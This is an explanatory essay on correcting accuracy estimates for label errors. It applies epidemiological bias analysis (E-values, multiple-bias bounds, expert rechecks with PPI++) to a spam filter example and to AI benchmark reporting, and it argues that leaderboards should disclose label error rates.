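The weight w measures how closely agreement with the old labels tracks being right. It is the covariance of the two on the checked items, divided by the variance of the agreement. Here w is 0.54, so the estimate is 94.0% + 0.54 × 0.5 points, or 94.3%. The 95% margin is about ±1.8 points, compared with ±2.3 using only the checked items (376 right out of 400). If the old labels were useless, w would be near zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the checked items. PPI++ chooses w from the data. A simpler version fixes w at 1, which gives 94.5% ± 2.2 here, hardly more precise than ignoring the unchecked items.

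The method doesn't require an assumed e or independent errors, because the experts judge the filter's answers directly. If the filter repeats a wrong label, the experts mark that answer wrong. However, the evaluator has to choose the checked items at random from the test set, or weight them if some were more likely to be chosen. The margin is also unreliable if the sample contains only a few mistakes.

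The estimate from expert rechecks still depends on the experts being right, so the factor-of-two check now applies to their error rate. If they mislabel 1% of messages, independently of the filter, the estimate rises from 94.3% to 95.2%. Halving their error rate to 0.5% gives 94.7%, and doubling it to 2% gives 96.1%. This range is 1.4 points wide, compared with almost 8 for the original labels. An evaluator who can get a few hundred messages rechecked should make this estimate the main result.

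### The dispute over bounds and assumptions

Epidemiologists disagree about whether analysts should commit to values for the things they do not know. The dispute is mainly about confounding by hidden factors. VanderWeele and Ding introduced the E-value, which VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, define as the weakest association, on the risk ratio scale, that a hidden confounder would need with both exposure and outcome to explain the result away. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1, it is

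E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

VanderWeele and colleagues want researchers to routinely report E-values for both the estimate and the confidence limit closest to no effect. The calculation uses only the published result. If the ratio is below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse.

*Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele, 2020) extends the approach to several biases at once, including misclassification. In one example, mothers of children with leukaemia reported less vitamin use in pregnancy than other mothers, with an odds ratio of 0.51 and an interval from 0.30 to 0.89. Mothers of sick children may be more likely to forget vitamins they took. If they forget 15% of the time and other mothers 10%, the odds that a mother who took vitamins reports them are 5.7 to 1 for mothers of sick children and 9 to 1 for the others. This difference in memory can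 bias the result by at most the ratio of these odds, 1.59.

A confounder such as a healthy lifestyle adds its own factor. For strengths a and b, the largest possible bias is ab/(a + b − 1). Smith and colleagues chose strengths of 1.22 and 2, which give 1.10. Together, the two biases could shift the result by a factor of at most 1.75, which would change the odds ratio to 0.89, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.56. Smith and colleagues also calculate a multi-bias E-value, the strength that all the biases would need to explain away the result if they were equally strong. It is 1.35 for this study, while the formula above gives 3.3 for confounding alone.

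Such bounds describe the worst case. The factor of 1.59 would apply only if nearly all mothers had taken vitamins. If half of each group had taken them and nobody had falsely reported taking them, the same forgetting rates would bias the odds ratio by a factor of only 1.11. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters are unlikely to be equally strong, and call the values "meaningless without a frame of reference".

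MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis* that the E-value implicitly assumes every exposed person has the hidden confounder. In their view, analysts who can name the confounder should use what they know about it, and the E-value may mislead them. When analysts cannot name it, they say, assuming such an extreme prevalence limits the E-value's practical use.

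Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, tested the bounds on 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, comparing the risk of a psychiatric diagnosis in those who had used certain painkillers and those who had not. Adjusting for 14 recorded factors gave a risk ratio of 1.15, which they took as the truth. Ignoring all 14 gave 1.24, a bias of only 7%, with an E-value of 1.79. But when they treated the 14 factors as one hidden confounder, its strengths were 9.9 and 261, because strength is defined as the largest contrast between any two combinations of the factors. With those strengths, the bound puts the lowest possible risk ratio at 0.13, which is almost no information. A confounder can be far stronger than the E-value and still cause little bias. They conclude that a large E-value can give false reassurance and a small one can cause needless doubt.

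VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that nobody can interpret an E-value without context, and give no cut-off for a large one. Their case for reporting E-values is partly practical, since 52 of 69 sampled papers without them did not discuss unmeasured confounding. They would count it as a success if the debate led researchers to use fuller methods instead.

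Both sides are partly right about label errors. Evaluators can measure the label error rate, so MacLehose and colleagues' argument for using available knowledge applies to it directly, and a report should state a value and its source. Shared errors are harder to measure, but their number must lie between zero and the total number of wrong labels. The spam filter's bounds of 85% and 95% follow from these limits and the assumed 5% label error rate, so they cannot become as extreme as Sjölander and Greenland's 0.13. A report can therefore give explicit assumed values for the error rates and bounds for the shared errors.

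### Two objections

A factor of two is a convention, but it roughly matches what a small audit can establish. An audit that finds ten wrong labels gives an interval from about half to nearly twice its estimate, as in the spam example. In an illustration by Lash and colleagues, an expert is fairly confident that a false-positive rate lies between 5% and 20%. Their calculation turns this into a distribution with a median of 10%, so the expert's range also runs from half to twice the median.

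Evaluators with better or worse information about the error rates should use a different factor. If an audit found 80 errors, its interval is narrower and more appropriate. Borrowed error rates need a wider interval, as the conflicting audits of BIRD show. Reporting the tipping point also lets readers apply whatever factor they prefer.

The width of a range is sometimes the important finding, which answers the other objection, that ranges as wide as 80% to 100% are useless. By the early 2000s, more than a dozen studies had linked household electromagnetic fields to childhood leukaemia, and the pooled interval for the relative risk was 1.3 to 2.3. Some groups called for costly measures such as moving power lines. Probabilistic bias analysis then showed that more plausible intervals could easily include no effect, as well as effects too large to fit the disease statistics. Lash and colleagues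 conclude that the evidence deserved less weight in that decision, and that the analysis was a reason to collect better data.

Even a wide range can be enough to make a decision. If the spam filter only had to beat an older one that is right 75% of the time, every row of the table would support the switch. If the range includes values both above and below the requirement, the table shows what to measure next. For the filter, that is how often it repeats wrong labels, and rechecking 400 test messages would resolve most of that uncertainty.

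The check is not always worth doing. Lash and colleagues consider bias analysis unnecessary when a study's sampling error alone is too large to distinguish between the competing explanations. This is often true of a test with 50 items. They consider bias analysis essential when a report recommends an action and plausible biases could change the decision. For an AI system, that includes a decision to release it.

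### What guidance asks for and what evaluators disclose

Regulators now ask for parts of this procedure in drug safety research. The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common rules for medicines regulators, published *General Principles on Planning, Designing, Analysing, and Reporting of Non-interventional Studies* (2025), which covers studies that use routinely collected data, such as insurance claims. Under this guideline, researchers who plan a bias analysis should name the accuracy measures, such as sensitivity and specificity, in the protocol, explain how they will measure them, and give confidence intervals for the corrected estimates. When they validate a variable, they should describe the population, time frame and reference standard, and discuss whether the result applies to the new study. The *TARGET Statement*, on observational studies that imitate a randomized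 trial, asks researchers to report each estimate with its precision and its sensitivity to the study's assumptions.

This guidance leaves the hardest choices to the researcher. ICH's section on sensitivity analysis gives no standard amount by which to vary the error rates. Wijesuriya and colleagues note that there is substantial advice on carrying out a bias analysis, but limited advice on systematically identifying which assumptions to test.

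Advice on AI evaluation has focused on automatic judges. The method of Lee and colleagues, for example, assumes that the human labels used for calibration are correct. Some benchmark builders disclose label errors in detail, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath, but reports on new models often give only the score. Readers may then not know which version of the labels the developer used, even though the version can change a score by several points, as it did for GPT-4 on WorkBench.

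Leaving disclosure to each developer invites selective reporting. VanderWeele and Mathur suspect that researchers tend to publish E-values only when they are large, and expect this to continue until journals require some form of sensitivity analysis. Benchmark publishers could similarly print an estimated label error rate, its source and the label version next to every score on a leaderboard. Developers would then all have to start from the same rate instead of choosing one that suits their own models.
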